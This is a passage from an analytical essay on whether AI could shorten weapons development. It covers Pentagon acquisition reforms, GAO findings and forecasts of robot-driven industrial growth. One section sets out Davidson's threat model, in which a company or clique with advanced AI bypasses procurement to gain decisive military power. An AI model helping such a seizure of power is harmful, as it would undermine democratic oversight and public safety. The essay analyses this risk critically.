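Ukraine's method depends on weapons that are cheap to lose, carry no crew and fail in view of soldiers. Larger uncrewed aircraft meet only some of these conditions. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded it for months in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to get rid of it. The aircraft carried no crew, but it was too valuable to test by crashing, and it flew from ships with people on them.

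A submarine meets none of the conditions. A navy builds few of them and puts a large crew in each, so it can't wait for combat to expose a weak hull and then retire the class. But it can apply the method to what the submarine carries, such as small uncrewed vehicles, decoys and software. These could change every few months while the hull stays the same, much as successive versions of the Polaris missile fit tubes of the same diameter.

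Interceptors differ by target. Ukraine already uses cheap drones to shoot down other drones. One of them, the Air Baby, entered combat in February 2026 and ranked tenth in a table of interceptions by the end of May, according to LB.ua (2026). If such an interceptor misses, the crew can often launch another.

Interceptor drones are too slow to stop ballistic missiles, and the rocket interceptors that can stop them take much longer to test. The THAAD missile-defence system received its first contract in 1992, began tests in 1995 and reached its first unit in 2008, after years of failed tests that the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. A design that fails in combat also leaves a city or an airbase undefended. Cheap interceptors such as the Air Baby can still help by destroying easier targets, such as attack drones, so that nobody needs to fire Patriot missiles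 at them.

Nuclear forces are furthest from Ukraine's method, because governments build them hoping never to use them. Officials discovered the W47 warhead's storage fault only years after the first Polaris patrol, whereas a Ukrainian crew usually learns within minutes of launch that a drone has failed.

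## Human approval: the Pentagon's 2025–2026 reforms

Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve a new drone from a year or more to as little as two weeks, mostly by rewriting its rules. Since April 2025 the Pentagon has been trying to do something similar for nearly everything it buys. Approval looks like the easiest slow stage to shorten because no physical process sets a minimum time for a signature, but officials often delay signing because they are waiting for evidence, and new rules don't make flight tests faster.

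Faster engineering would make approval matter more. Abolishing the 18 months of approval, with no other change, would make the illustrative 144-month programme only 14% faster. If design were already ten times faster and production overlapped testing, the programme would take 64.8 months, and approval would be 28% of that. Abolishing approval would then cut the total to 46.8 months and raise the speed-up over the original programme from 2.22 to 3.08.

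### What officials have to approve

A major American weapon needs several approvals. Military planners agree on its requirements, meaning what it must do. Congress provides the money, usually one year at a time. Test officials approve a plan of trials. Security officials decide whether to grant an authorisation to operate, which allows the weapon's software to run on military networks. Senior officials then decide on production, first at a low rate and later at the full rate.

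| Approval | Who can change the rules | Main change in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The Pentagon | An order to end the joint requirements process |
| Funding | Congress | Plans to manage money by groups of related weapons |
| Test plans | Mostly the Pentagon, but the law requires operational tests before full-rate production of major weapons | Plans tailored to each programme, and a smaller test office |
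| Security authorisation | Mostly the Pentagon | Faster acceptance of another office's authorisation |
| Production | The Pentagon, within the law on testing | Less reporting for programmes on the fast route |

Approval times vary widely between programmes. The F-35 programme spent most of its long wait for a full-rate production decision waiting for its simulator, so faster approvals could have saved six months at most. The T-7A better supports the reformers' case, because the Air Force took 21 months after the prototype's first flight to choose a winner and award the contract.

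Funding is the hardest of the five to speed up by memorandum. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how budget planning leads officials to secure money years ahead, before they understand what a programme will need. They then have a reason to sign a large contract quickly, because uncommitted money may go to another programme.

### From the April 2025 order to the AI strategy

President Trump told the Pentagon in Executive Order 14265, of 9 April 2025, to plan reforms to how it buys weapons and to eliminate unnecessary internal rules. The order started the changes that followed, though it did not itself shorten any programme.

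The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant work there. The office still assesses major weapons and reports to Congress, as the law requires, and its annual review for fiscal 2025 covered the T-7A and the F-35. The cut was meant to save time, but with fewer people to examine test plans and results, the office could take longer to report.

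Hegseth issued two memoranda on 7 November 2025. In one he set out to turn the acquisition system into a faster "Warfighting Acquisition System". In the other he ordered an end to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which the armed services had agreed requirements. An accompanying strategy, as GAO summarises it, calls for test plans that fit the size and type of each programme. Officials also want to replace the analysis of alternatives, a formal comparison of possible solutions. They are considering a new route that would deliver linked sensors and weapons within 24 months of a commander's request, using commercial products. In the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, they also plan to use AI to reduce paperwork. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, although only Congress can formally change the name.)

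Congress then wrote several reforms into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, including more competition and a preference for commercial products. The Pentagon also made changes without waiting for new regulations. According to a Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2026), 31 class deviations took effect on 1 February 2026, each letting officials depart from a procurement rule for a whole category of contracts.

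The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. He lists security authorisation, testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" to remove, and tells staff to approach risk as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any requirement that is not in law and send other obstacles to more senior officials. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that Hegseth also made the under secretary the department's single chief technology officer that day. The person responsible for speeding up new technology therefore also oversees the waivers.

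Hegseth also wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The data rule could help engineers who want to train an AI on past test results, though it does not cover company-owned records.

The strategy names seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence (what analysts learn about foreign weapons) into American weapons in "hours not years". Of the official targets, this is the closest to the forecasts that AI will shorten fielding from years to weeks.

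### Results by November 2026

The clearest results so far are changes to the rules. GAO's average of just over 12 years can't yet show whether the new rules work, because it covers programmes that began under the old ones. The Reagan Foundation's annual report card (2026) still listed procurement among the obstacles to American technological superiority, but it came out only months after the main reforms.

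One promising case is Merops, a cheap interceptor drone. It became an Army programme of record (a formal part of the Army's plans) in 142 days, according to The War Zone's *Rebuilding the Arsenal 2026* (2026). The Army had already rushed the drone to NATO allies after drone incursions, so the 142 days cover the time officials took to adopt an existing weapon, not its design and first tests.

Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, credited the November strategy with the agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. The newsletter *Low Cost Munitions, Higher Quantity Ships* quotes him as saying the department was "accelerating testing timelines". The purchases are due to begin in 2027, so nobody can yet know how much time the new approach has saved or how well the missiles work.

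Progress on the AI projects is uneven. Swarm Forge, which tests groups of autonomous systems with combat units, attracted 133 proposals for its second event. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies to take part from 22 to 26 June 2026. The event was scheduled about two weeks before the six-month deadline.

GenAI.mil, the project that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI, already offered Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026, nearly eight months after Hegseth set the 30-day target (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This shows how long a supplier's first connection can take, but it doesn't prove that the department misses its target, because connecting a new supplier is a bigger job than updating a model already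 in the system.

Hegseth's board can waive the department's own rules, but companies still have to agree to sign contracts. *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, a report in the Saudi daily Okaz, lists seven technology companies that have signed agreements for classified work with the Pentagon. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was absent because of a dispute with the department.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results from Open Arsenal or a list of the waivers its board has granted. Some of this work may be classified. Outsiders also have less information than before, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The AI office that runs the projects is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its new website no longer lists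 its current priorities and names only two of its leaders. The department says existing programmes continue without interruption.

Whether "hours" is realistic depends on what counts as a weapon. If analysts learn which frequencies a new jammer uses, an AI might write a software change for a drone's radio the same day. A unit could install it that evening if testers had already approved the drone and the limits within which its software may change. Somebody would still have to check that the change had not broken anything else, as the F-35's 30R08 software did. A new missile would need parts and a factory, which could not be ready in hours even if approvals were waived.

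### Where the earlier fast route slowed down

The Pentagon has already tried removing approvals. Congress created the five-year middle tier of acquisition in 2015 so that programmes could skip much of the usual process. If paperwork had been the main cause of delay, most of these programmes should have delivered quickly.

Of the 40 programmes that took the route, 18 began with immature technology. GAO judges maturity on a scale of one to nine, where seven means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programmes started at three or four, when engineers are still working in the laboratory. Eleven started without identifying the technologies they depended on. The Army's XM30 fighting vehicle programme identified its technologies only seven years after it joined the route, and several then turned out to be immature.

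Many of the programmes were delayed at the next slow stage. Two hypersonic missile programmes have fallen at least a year behind. The Navy ended a third, an air-launched anti-ship missile, without delivering anything usable. A programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber began on the fast route, moved to the ordinary one and is now expected to take 14 years in all, longer than the average major programme. GAO concludes there is growing evidence that the fast route does not deliver usable weapons faster.

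The comparison is limited because nobody knows how long the same programmes would have taken under the ordinary rules. They might have taken even longer, but in that case managers would have had to deal with the immature technology under either route, and the fast one would have saved only the approval time.

GAO wants the Pentagon to require mature technology at the start of a programme, or to develop immature parts separately, and the department agreed. The rule would make programmes look faster, but as with the F-15EX, part of the gain would come from measuring from a later date. Units actually get equipment sooner when managers leave a late technology out of the first version and field the parts that are ready.

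A review is worth the time it takes if it prevents a longer delay. Suppose a review of technical maturity takes three months, and missing an immature technology delays a programme by 12 months. If 45% of programmes have such a technology, as GAO found, skipping the review saves three months but adds an average delay of 5.4 months. The review therefore saves time overall if it catches more than 56% of the problems and managers act on what it finds. A fault in a $500 drone causes a much shorter delay, so a three-month review would rarely make sense there.

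By this reasoning, maturity reviews are among the last approvals the Pentagon should cut. In its November strategy, officials want to use technology maturation plans to oversee middle-tier programmes, but they also suggest that reviews during prototyping could cover only how the parts fit together. That would work for a programme like the F-15EX, which began with mature technology. For a missile with an untested engine, it would leave out the most important question, which is whether the engine works.

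### Waste, failures and the reformers' reply

Critics fear that the department will remove useful checks along with the useless ones. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an "extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building ways to test and assure AI. She added that Hegseth's strategy allows waivers without mentioning any controls to replace the waived rules. For example, a unit might receive a new model before testers knew how often it misidentified targets, with no requirement to limit its use in the meantime.

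Kane and Chaudhry's warning that a waiver does not create trained testers applies here too. Most of the programmes GAO surveyed were not replacing the staff they had lost. A department with fewer testers and fewer required tests will presumably find fewer faults before a weapon reaches its users.

The Army's augmented-reality headset programme supports the critics. GAO reports that the programme, worth an estimated $1.8 billion, made nearly 10,000 headsets across its first two versions. They did not meet soldiers' needs, so the Army will put them in storage and perhaps use some for testing. As a middle-tier programme, it had been through fewer approvals than usual. The Navy ordered six frigates for more than $3.4 billion before finishing the basic design, and later stopped work on four. In both cases, officials committed the money before they had good evidence that the product would work.

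Pricing rules raise a similar problem. American law generally requires companies to certify their costs on large contracts awarded without competition, but it exempts commercial products. Under the new preference for commercial products, officials will negotiate more often without those figures. They can still get a fair price if several companies compete, but they may not if there is only one supplier. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 parts sold by TransDigm, an aircraft parts maker, and found that the company had earned excess profits on 46 of them.

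Reformers reply that delay also does harm, and that the old system's checks did not prevent waste. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the department would treat barriers, including those in testing, as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the strategy he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They have evidence. OCX, the GPS control system, spent 13 years in the traditional process before the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026. Tanker delays have forced the Air Force to spend heavily to keep 40- and 50-year-old aircraft flying.

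They also argue that commercial firms avoid military work because of its accounting rules, and that lighter rules would bring in more competitors and lower prices. This is a good argument for small drones, where 25 companies took part in the Pentagon's first contest, but a poor one for a part that only one company makes.

Both sides can cite GAO's findings, but its advice differs from what either side recommends. The leading companies it studied review each product at least every six months, stop weak projects early and release the largest sums only after they have validated a design. A 12-year programme run this way would have about 24 reviews instead of a handful of major milestones. Each would be quicker, because officials would judge six months of new results rather than years of promises. AI could assemble the evidence for each review. In reports since 2022, GAO has recommended building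 this approach into Pentagon policy, but the department has implemented almost none of those recommendations.

### Davidson's argument about slow procurement

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks slow procurement could itself become dangerous. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, he predicts that AI will make technology advance much faster and, based on what people in Washington tell him, that the military will still adopt it slowly. If progress runs at 30 times its recent pace, a three-year procurement delay would leave the military with equipment about 90 years out of date, which he rounds to a century. A one-year delay would leave it 30 years behind.

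Davidson then considers a company, or a clique inside the government, that ignores the normal procedures. The American military spends about $1 trillion a year. He suggests that such a group, with technology 30 to 100 years ahead, might defeat it with $10 billion, a hundredth of that sum. Only the military may legally buy weapons, so no legitimate organisation would take the opportunity first.

The size of the lead depends on the difference between the two sides' delays:

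lead = pace of progress × (official delay − rogue actor's delay)

The rogue actor also has to test and build its weapons. If the official three years include testing and production, and the rogue actor needs two years for them, its lead is 30 years rather than 90. If it needs three years, it has no lead. But if the official delay comes entirely from approvals, both sides spend the same time on testing and production, and the 90-year lead remains.

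Slow tests and factories also limit how fast weapons can improve. In the illustrative programme, making design ten times faster produces new weapons only 1.43 times as fast. At that pace, a three-year delay leaves the military a little over four years behind. That estimate is probably too low, because designers might make larger advances with each weapon, but reaching 30 years would also require much faster physical work.

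If that happened and every stage except approval became 30 times faster, the illustrative programme's 126 months of other work would take about four months, and the 18 months of approval would be 81% of the total. A rogue actor that skipped approval would finish 18 months ahead, equivalent to 45 years of work at the original speed. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if engineers have already solved the problems of testing and production.

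The $10 billion also looks small at today's prices. It would buy about 330 collaborative combat aircraft at their ceiling price, with nothing left for missiles, pilots or development. Lockheed Martin alone is spending $8 billion to $9 billion on munitions plants. More advanced technology might be far cheaper to build, as Davidson's argument requires, but a small force would still need to replace its losses, and its factories and test flights would be hard to hide.

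Software is the most worrying case, because a cyber weapon needs no factory or test range, and an AI company can use its newest model before anyone else has it. On Davidson's assumptions, the Pentagon would be two and a half years behind, counting from the day of public release, even if it met its 30-day target. A company that had already used the model internally for several months would have a much larger lead.

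Davidson proposes making official procurement much faster, probably by automating it, and admits that this will seem counterintuitive to people who want to keep AI out of the military. Alternatively, governments could delay rapid technological progress until procurement is both fast and safe. He also suggests better monitoring for secret weapons work, which seems likely to work for finding a hidden missile factory but not a hidden program.

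Faster procurement could also worsen one of the dangers he describes. A clique inside the government would have to get past the officials who approve requirements, money, tests and production. If a single board can waive most of those approvals, the clique needs to control only that board. AI could draft the documents and check the test data in hours while separate officials still made the decisions. That would remove much of the waiting and leave people able to refuse.

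## Robot factories: the claim that AI could speed up production itself

Davidson's warning about slow procurement is strongest if testing and production also become much faster, and he has argued elsewhere that production would. Factories expand slowly today partly because people have to build them, install the machines and learn the work, and companies can't manufacture more workers. If AI could control robots well enough to do all of this work, including making more robots, Amdahl's law would still hold, but production would move from the fixed part of the schedule to the part that speeds up.

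### From AI-directed workers to robots that build robots

Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this prospect an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect it to begin after AI has automated most work done on computers, and to go more slowly than progress in software. A company that has trained a good AI can run millions of copies at once, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. They divide the explosion into three phases: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on an atomic scale.

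Under AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work and an AI tells them how. The AI watches workers through phones or sensors they carry, corrects them and finds better procedures for the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three rough factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instruction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better organisation might triple it. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round to about ten times more physical output.

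Each factor is plausible, but multiplying them probably overstates the gain. Some of the best firms' advantage comes from better workers, which the estimate partly counts twice, and some comes from better machines, which instructions can't supply. Twice as many workers would also need more equipment and materials. A missile assembly plant with far more productive staff would still have to wait for seekers from a supplier whose machines were already running all day. AI direction would help more where skilled people are scarce, as maintainers were for the T-7A test aircraft. It could also start before robot factories, because it doesn't need capable robots.

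In autonomous robot factories, machines do all the physical work under AI control. The network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself by making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on. Davidson and Hadshar measure the pace by how long the world's robots take to double in number. The latest doubling took six years. Using two methods, they estimate that it would take about one year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to direct it.

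Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in a method that compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to a little under half of its physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. They think skilled direction by AI could make this two to four times faster, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

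Their other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a share of the cost of an existing factory, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks. They therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of today's price. Wages would presumably fall as robots multiplied, so the method applies only to the start of the process.

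Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take three years, the next three would take 18 months, so there would be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years. Atomic-scale machines could multiply even faster, because small things reproduce more quickly than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and Davidson and Hadshar treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. Nobody has designed an atomic-scale machine that could make a missile, so this phase doesn't help estimate a schedule.

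### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and nobody consumed any of the output. The data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

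An imaginary economy with a single industry shows how the calculation works. Let a be the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and services, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k the value of the buildings and machines needed for each dollar of annual output. The growth rate is then

g = (1 − a − d) / k

and the doubling time is 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If a is 0.45, d is 0.05 and k is 0.8, each dollar of output leaves 50 cents for expansion, and each extra dollar of annual output needs 80 cents of new capital. The economy grows at a rate of 0.625 a year and doubles in about 13 months. If people consume half of the 50 cents, it doubles in 27 months. Real economies grow far more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because new factories would be useless without workers to staff them.

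With 402 industries, the letters become tables of numbers, and g becomes the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find. With American production methods of 2017, Binder finds that they could double roughly every year. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, he allows for robots at $30,000 each, construction delays and costlier mining, and still gets a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run at an emergency pace, or nine months if they never stop. Allowing for consumption lengthens these to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Data from other industrial countries give similar results. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, he lets producers adapt their methods to robots, which lowers his central estimate to between four and eight months.

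These speeds assume an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes too few machine tools to grow that fast, and *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* estimates how long the change would take. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. Its output could not double within two years of full automation, would probably double in about four, and could double again in another two. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use or are unsuitable for making machines, as houses are.

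Binder's method is the best available evidence that growth this fast is physically possible, because it counts what industries buy and assumes no new technology beyond the automation. It is much weaker evidence about any particular product. The tables treat each industry's output as a single good, so a dollar spent on a common chemical counts the same as a dollar spent on the oxidiser for rocket motors, and the tables would not show an oxidiser shortage. Readers of his series raised this objection about advanced computer chips, and Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that companies could make up for long lead times by starting more production. He also accepted that the data for one of his larger industries might hide a chip shortage.

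He argues that even if people had to keep one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it. That matches Amdahl's ceiling for a serial fraction of 5%. But if the freed workers can't do the remaining task, the formula that Jones and Tonetti use, with an elasticity of 0.3, allows only a 3.6-fold increase. A motor plant in wartime may have to manage with the technicians it already employs, whereas a whole economy has decades to train school-leavers for the remaining jobs.

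If Binder is right, the military stakes are large. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the rival's production. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage.

### How fast robot production is growing now

These estimates describe factories that nobody has built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, start from existing factories. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion.

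| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Humanoid output is growing much faster, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Few humanoids can yet do much useful work.

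The part most likely to limit humanoid production is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four cycloidal reducers, of which it makes about 2 million. Existing factories could therefore supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025, and only if no other industry bought any reducers. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise. Makers' current plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and a surge in demand might raise that to between 5 and 15 million.

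New factories also take time. A company can build one in six to nine months in China if it hurries, but the same project usually takes two years or more in the West. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. If a surge in demand began at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity rather than robots. Drones are an exception. Their production can grow quickly without an industrial explosion, as Ukraine's workshops showed, and Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030.

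Their historical comparisons are mixed. During the Second World War, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with huge government investment. In the cases closest to robotics, sudden demand made growth 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. The same speedup would cut the doubling time for robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months. Urgent demand alone might therefore bring robot production close to the one-year doubling that Davidson and Binder expect from full automation, at least for a few years.

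Much of the gap between three years and one year comes from what each calculation includes. Denain and Rivière don't model superintelligent managers, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they think would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots. Binder compared his model with theirs. His passes 20 million robots about four years after automation, broadly in line with their figures for 2030, and most of the difference appears later. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects even the early growth to be slower, and thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

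### Converting car plants

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, describes a much faster expansion. In 2028, superintelligent AI persuades the American and Chinese governments to set up special economic zones where officials waive most rules. It directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they convert existing factories to make robots. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Some of the new capacity is used to make weapons, but most is used to expand production further.

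*AI 2027* takes the conversion of American industry in the Second World War as its model and assumes that AI could convert factories about five times faster. A note acknowledges that nobody has ever converted assembly lines at that speed, but calls it plausible because an AI could guide each worker over the phone while tracking every delivery from every supplier.

Their estimate that a robot economy could double in a year comes partly from the weight of a car factory. They scale up from the weight of the Empire State Building and conclude that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, which is more than its own weight. This is a poor measure of reproduction, because the plant mostly assembles steel, batteries and electronics made elsewhere, and a robot economy would have to copy the steel mills and battery plants too. Binder's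 tables include those industries and still give a doubling time of about a year, so his calculation supports the scenario better than the factory's weight does.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander is himself sceptical of the scenario's speed, though he writes that he has only "vague heuristics" to set against the other forecasters' work. He cites Willow Run, a factory Ford built for the American government, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the request. The scenario requires superintelligence to manage a comparable change in one year.

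Todd notes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing some 135 billion kilograms. If converted car plants turned half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. But at six planetary reducers each, those robots would need nearly 1,700 times the world's present output of that part. Readers in an online discussion, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, argued that humanoids have many more joints than cars, that making a billion a year might take ten times the world's lithium production, and that their motors need rare earth metals already in short supply. One reader argued that machines running 20 hours a day would need far more maintenance than cars do, and Todd accepted that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two.

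Kokotajlo replied that early robots could be slow, plug into the wall and wear out within a year, and still be good enough to staff a factory. He guessed that output would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Todd thinks superintelligence might make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history, but that reaching a billion robots could also take much longer than five years. They disagree mostly about how much good management can achieve when parts are scarce, and no historical case involves managers as capable as the ones Kokotajlo imagines.

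### When robots could double a missile line's output

Suppose a missile line and its suppliers employ 20,000 people on physical work. Binder assumes that one robot working round the clock replaces about four full-time workers, so doubling the line's output would take 5,000 robots, along with a second set of machines. If the line begins with R capable robots and their number doubles every T years, the wait is

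years = T × log₂(5,000 / R)

| Robots available at the start | Doublings needed | Wait if robots double every three years | Wait if they double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | none | none |
| 2,500 | 1 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 625 | 3 | 9 years | 3 years |
| 50 | 6.6 | 20 years | 6.6 years |

The doubling time matters a lot if the production line has to start with few robots. But companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If those could do the work, a government that prioritized missiles would have enough robots immediately. For a single important weapon, the number of robots is therefore a smaller obstacle than their abilities.

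The line also needs parts. If it starts with 2,500 robots that double every year, the robots are ready after 12 months, but rocket motors ordered on the first day arrive after 30 months. Faster robot growth would save no time unless robots also shortened the wait for motors. They might, since robots could help make the chemicals, cases and equipment that motor makers wait for.

An industrial explosion would save the most time on large arsenals. If the interceptor factory doubled its output every year from a starting rate of 600 a year, it would make the 13,773 missiles the US Army wants in about 49 months, compared with 104 under the planned expansion. The first battery's 230 missiles would still take about four months.

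### Epoch AI's three steps, applied to an interceptor

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth don't show how long a given weapon would take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody tries to estimate this for any specific technology. Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but rarely how hard it would be to build the technologies they expect from it. The essay proposes three steps: define one technology concretely, state what the AI can do and what equipment it has, then estimate how long development would take. The only public example of such an estimate that Epoch AI knows of is Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which he finds could double in weeks if robot labour were abundant. The essay considers comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence about doubling times.

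The essay answers three objections. The first is that people have already done such work. Epoch AI replies that earlier studies mostly estimated economic growth or described possible designs without stating what the AI could do. The second is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, though it admits to choosing examples that suit its case. The third is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests assuming a billion AIs that only match human experts. If they could build something within a few years, smarter AIs could too. Failure by these AIs wouldn't show that smarter ones would also fail, because a smarter AI might find a design that avoids the slow part.

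The example is a new interceptor that fits existing Patriot launchers and needs a new rocket motor. It counts as fielded when one trained battery has 230 of them. The example assumes unlimited AI engineers as good as the best human ones, working either with today's factories or with enough robots that can do any factory job. Each stage starts when the previous one ends. The months in the table are guesses, except for the 30-month wait for motors.

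| Stage | AI engineers, today's factories | AI engineers and capable robots |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 5 |
| Building the first test missiles | 12 | 4 |
| Two cycles of tests and fixes | 18 | 10 |
| Approval | 6 | 6 |
| Building 230 missiles | 30 | 6 |
| Total months | 71 | 31 |

The 40 months saved depend mainly on robots being able to do every necessary job. If they could do everything except the work in the motor plant, the last stage would go back to 30 months and the total would rise to 55. Binder thinks general AI would have this ability, because an AI that could do any remote job could also operate machinery, though he says today's AI is not close to being that general. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so suitable hardware has existed for decades and only the control has been missing. The roboticist Rodney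 Brooks has called Elon Musk's vision of robots in the home "pure fantasy thinking", according to Fortune (2026), but his objection is more to humanoids than to automated factories. He expects successful robots to have wheels and not to look human, and Binder doesn't expect his robots to look human either.

The project's start date matters almost as much. An interceptor project begun ten years after robots became capable could draw on a large robot industry, as the right-hand column assumes. If it began in the year robots became capable, it would have to compete with every other customer for scarce machine tools, and in Binder's model electricity takes about four years to double. Forecasters who predict fast fielding seldom specify which start date they assume.

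Robots could build replacement missiles faster and work at the range all night, so each test cycle in the table takes five months instead of nine. But the number of cycles depends on how unusual the design is. An interceptor with an unfamiliar heat shield might need four cycles instead of two, which would add ten months. Even if robots built every missile instantly, design, two test cycles and approval would take 21 months. To field the interceptor in weeks, designers would also have to get it right the first time, and officials would have to approve it after a very short test.
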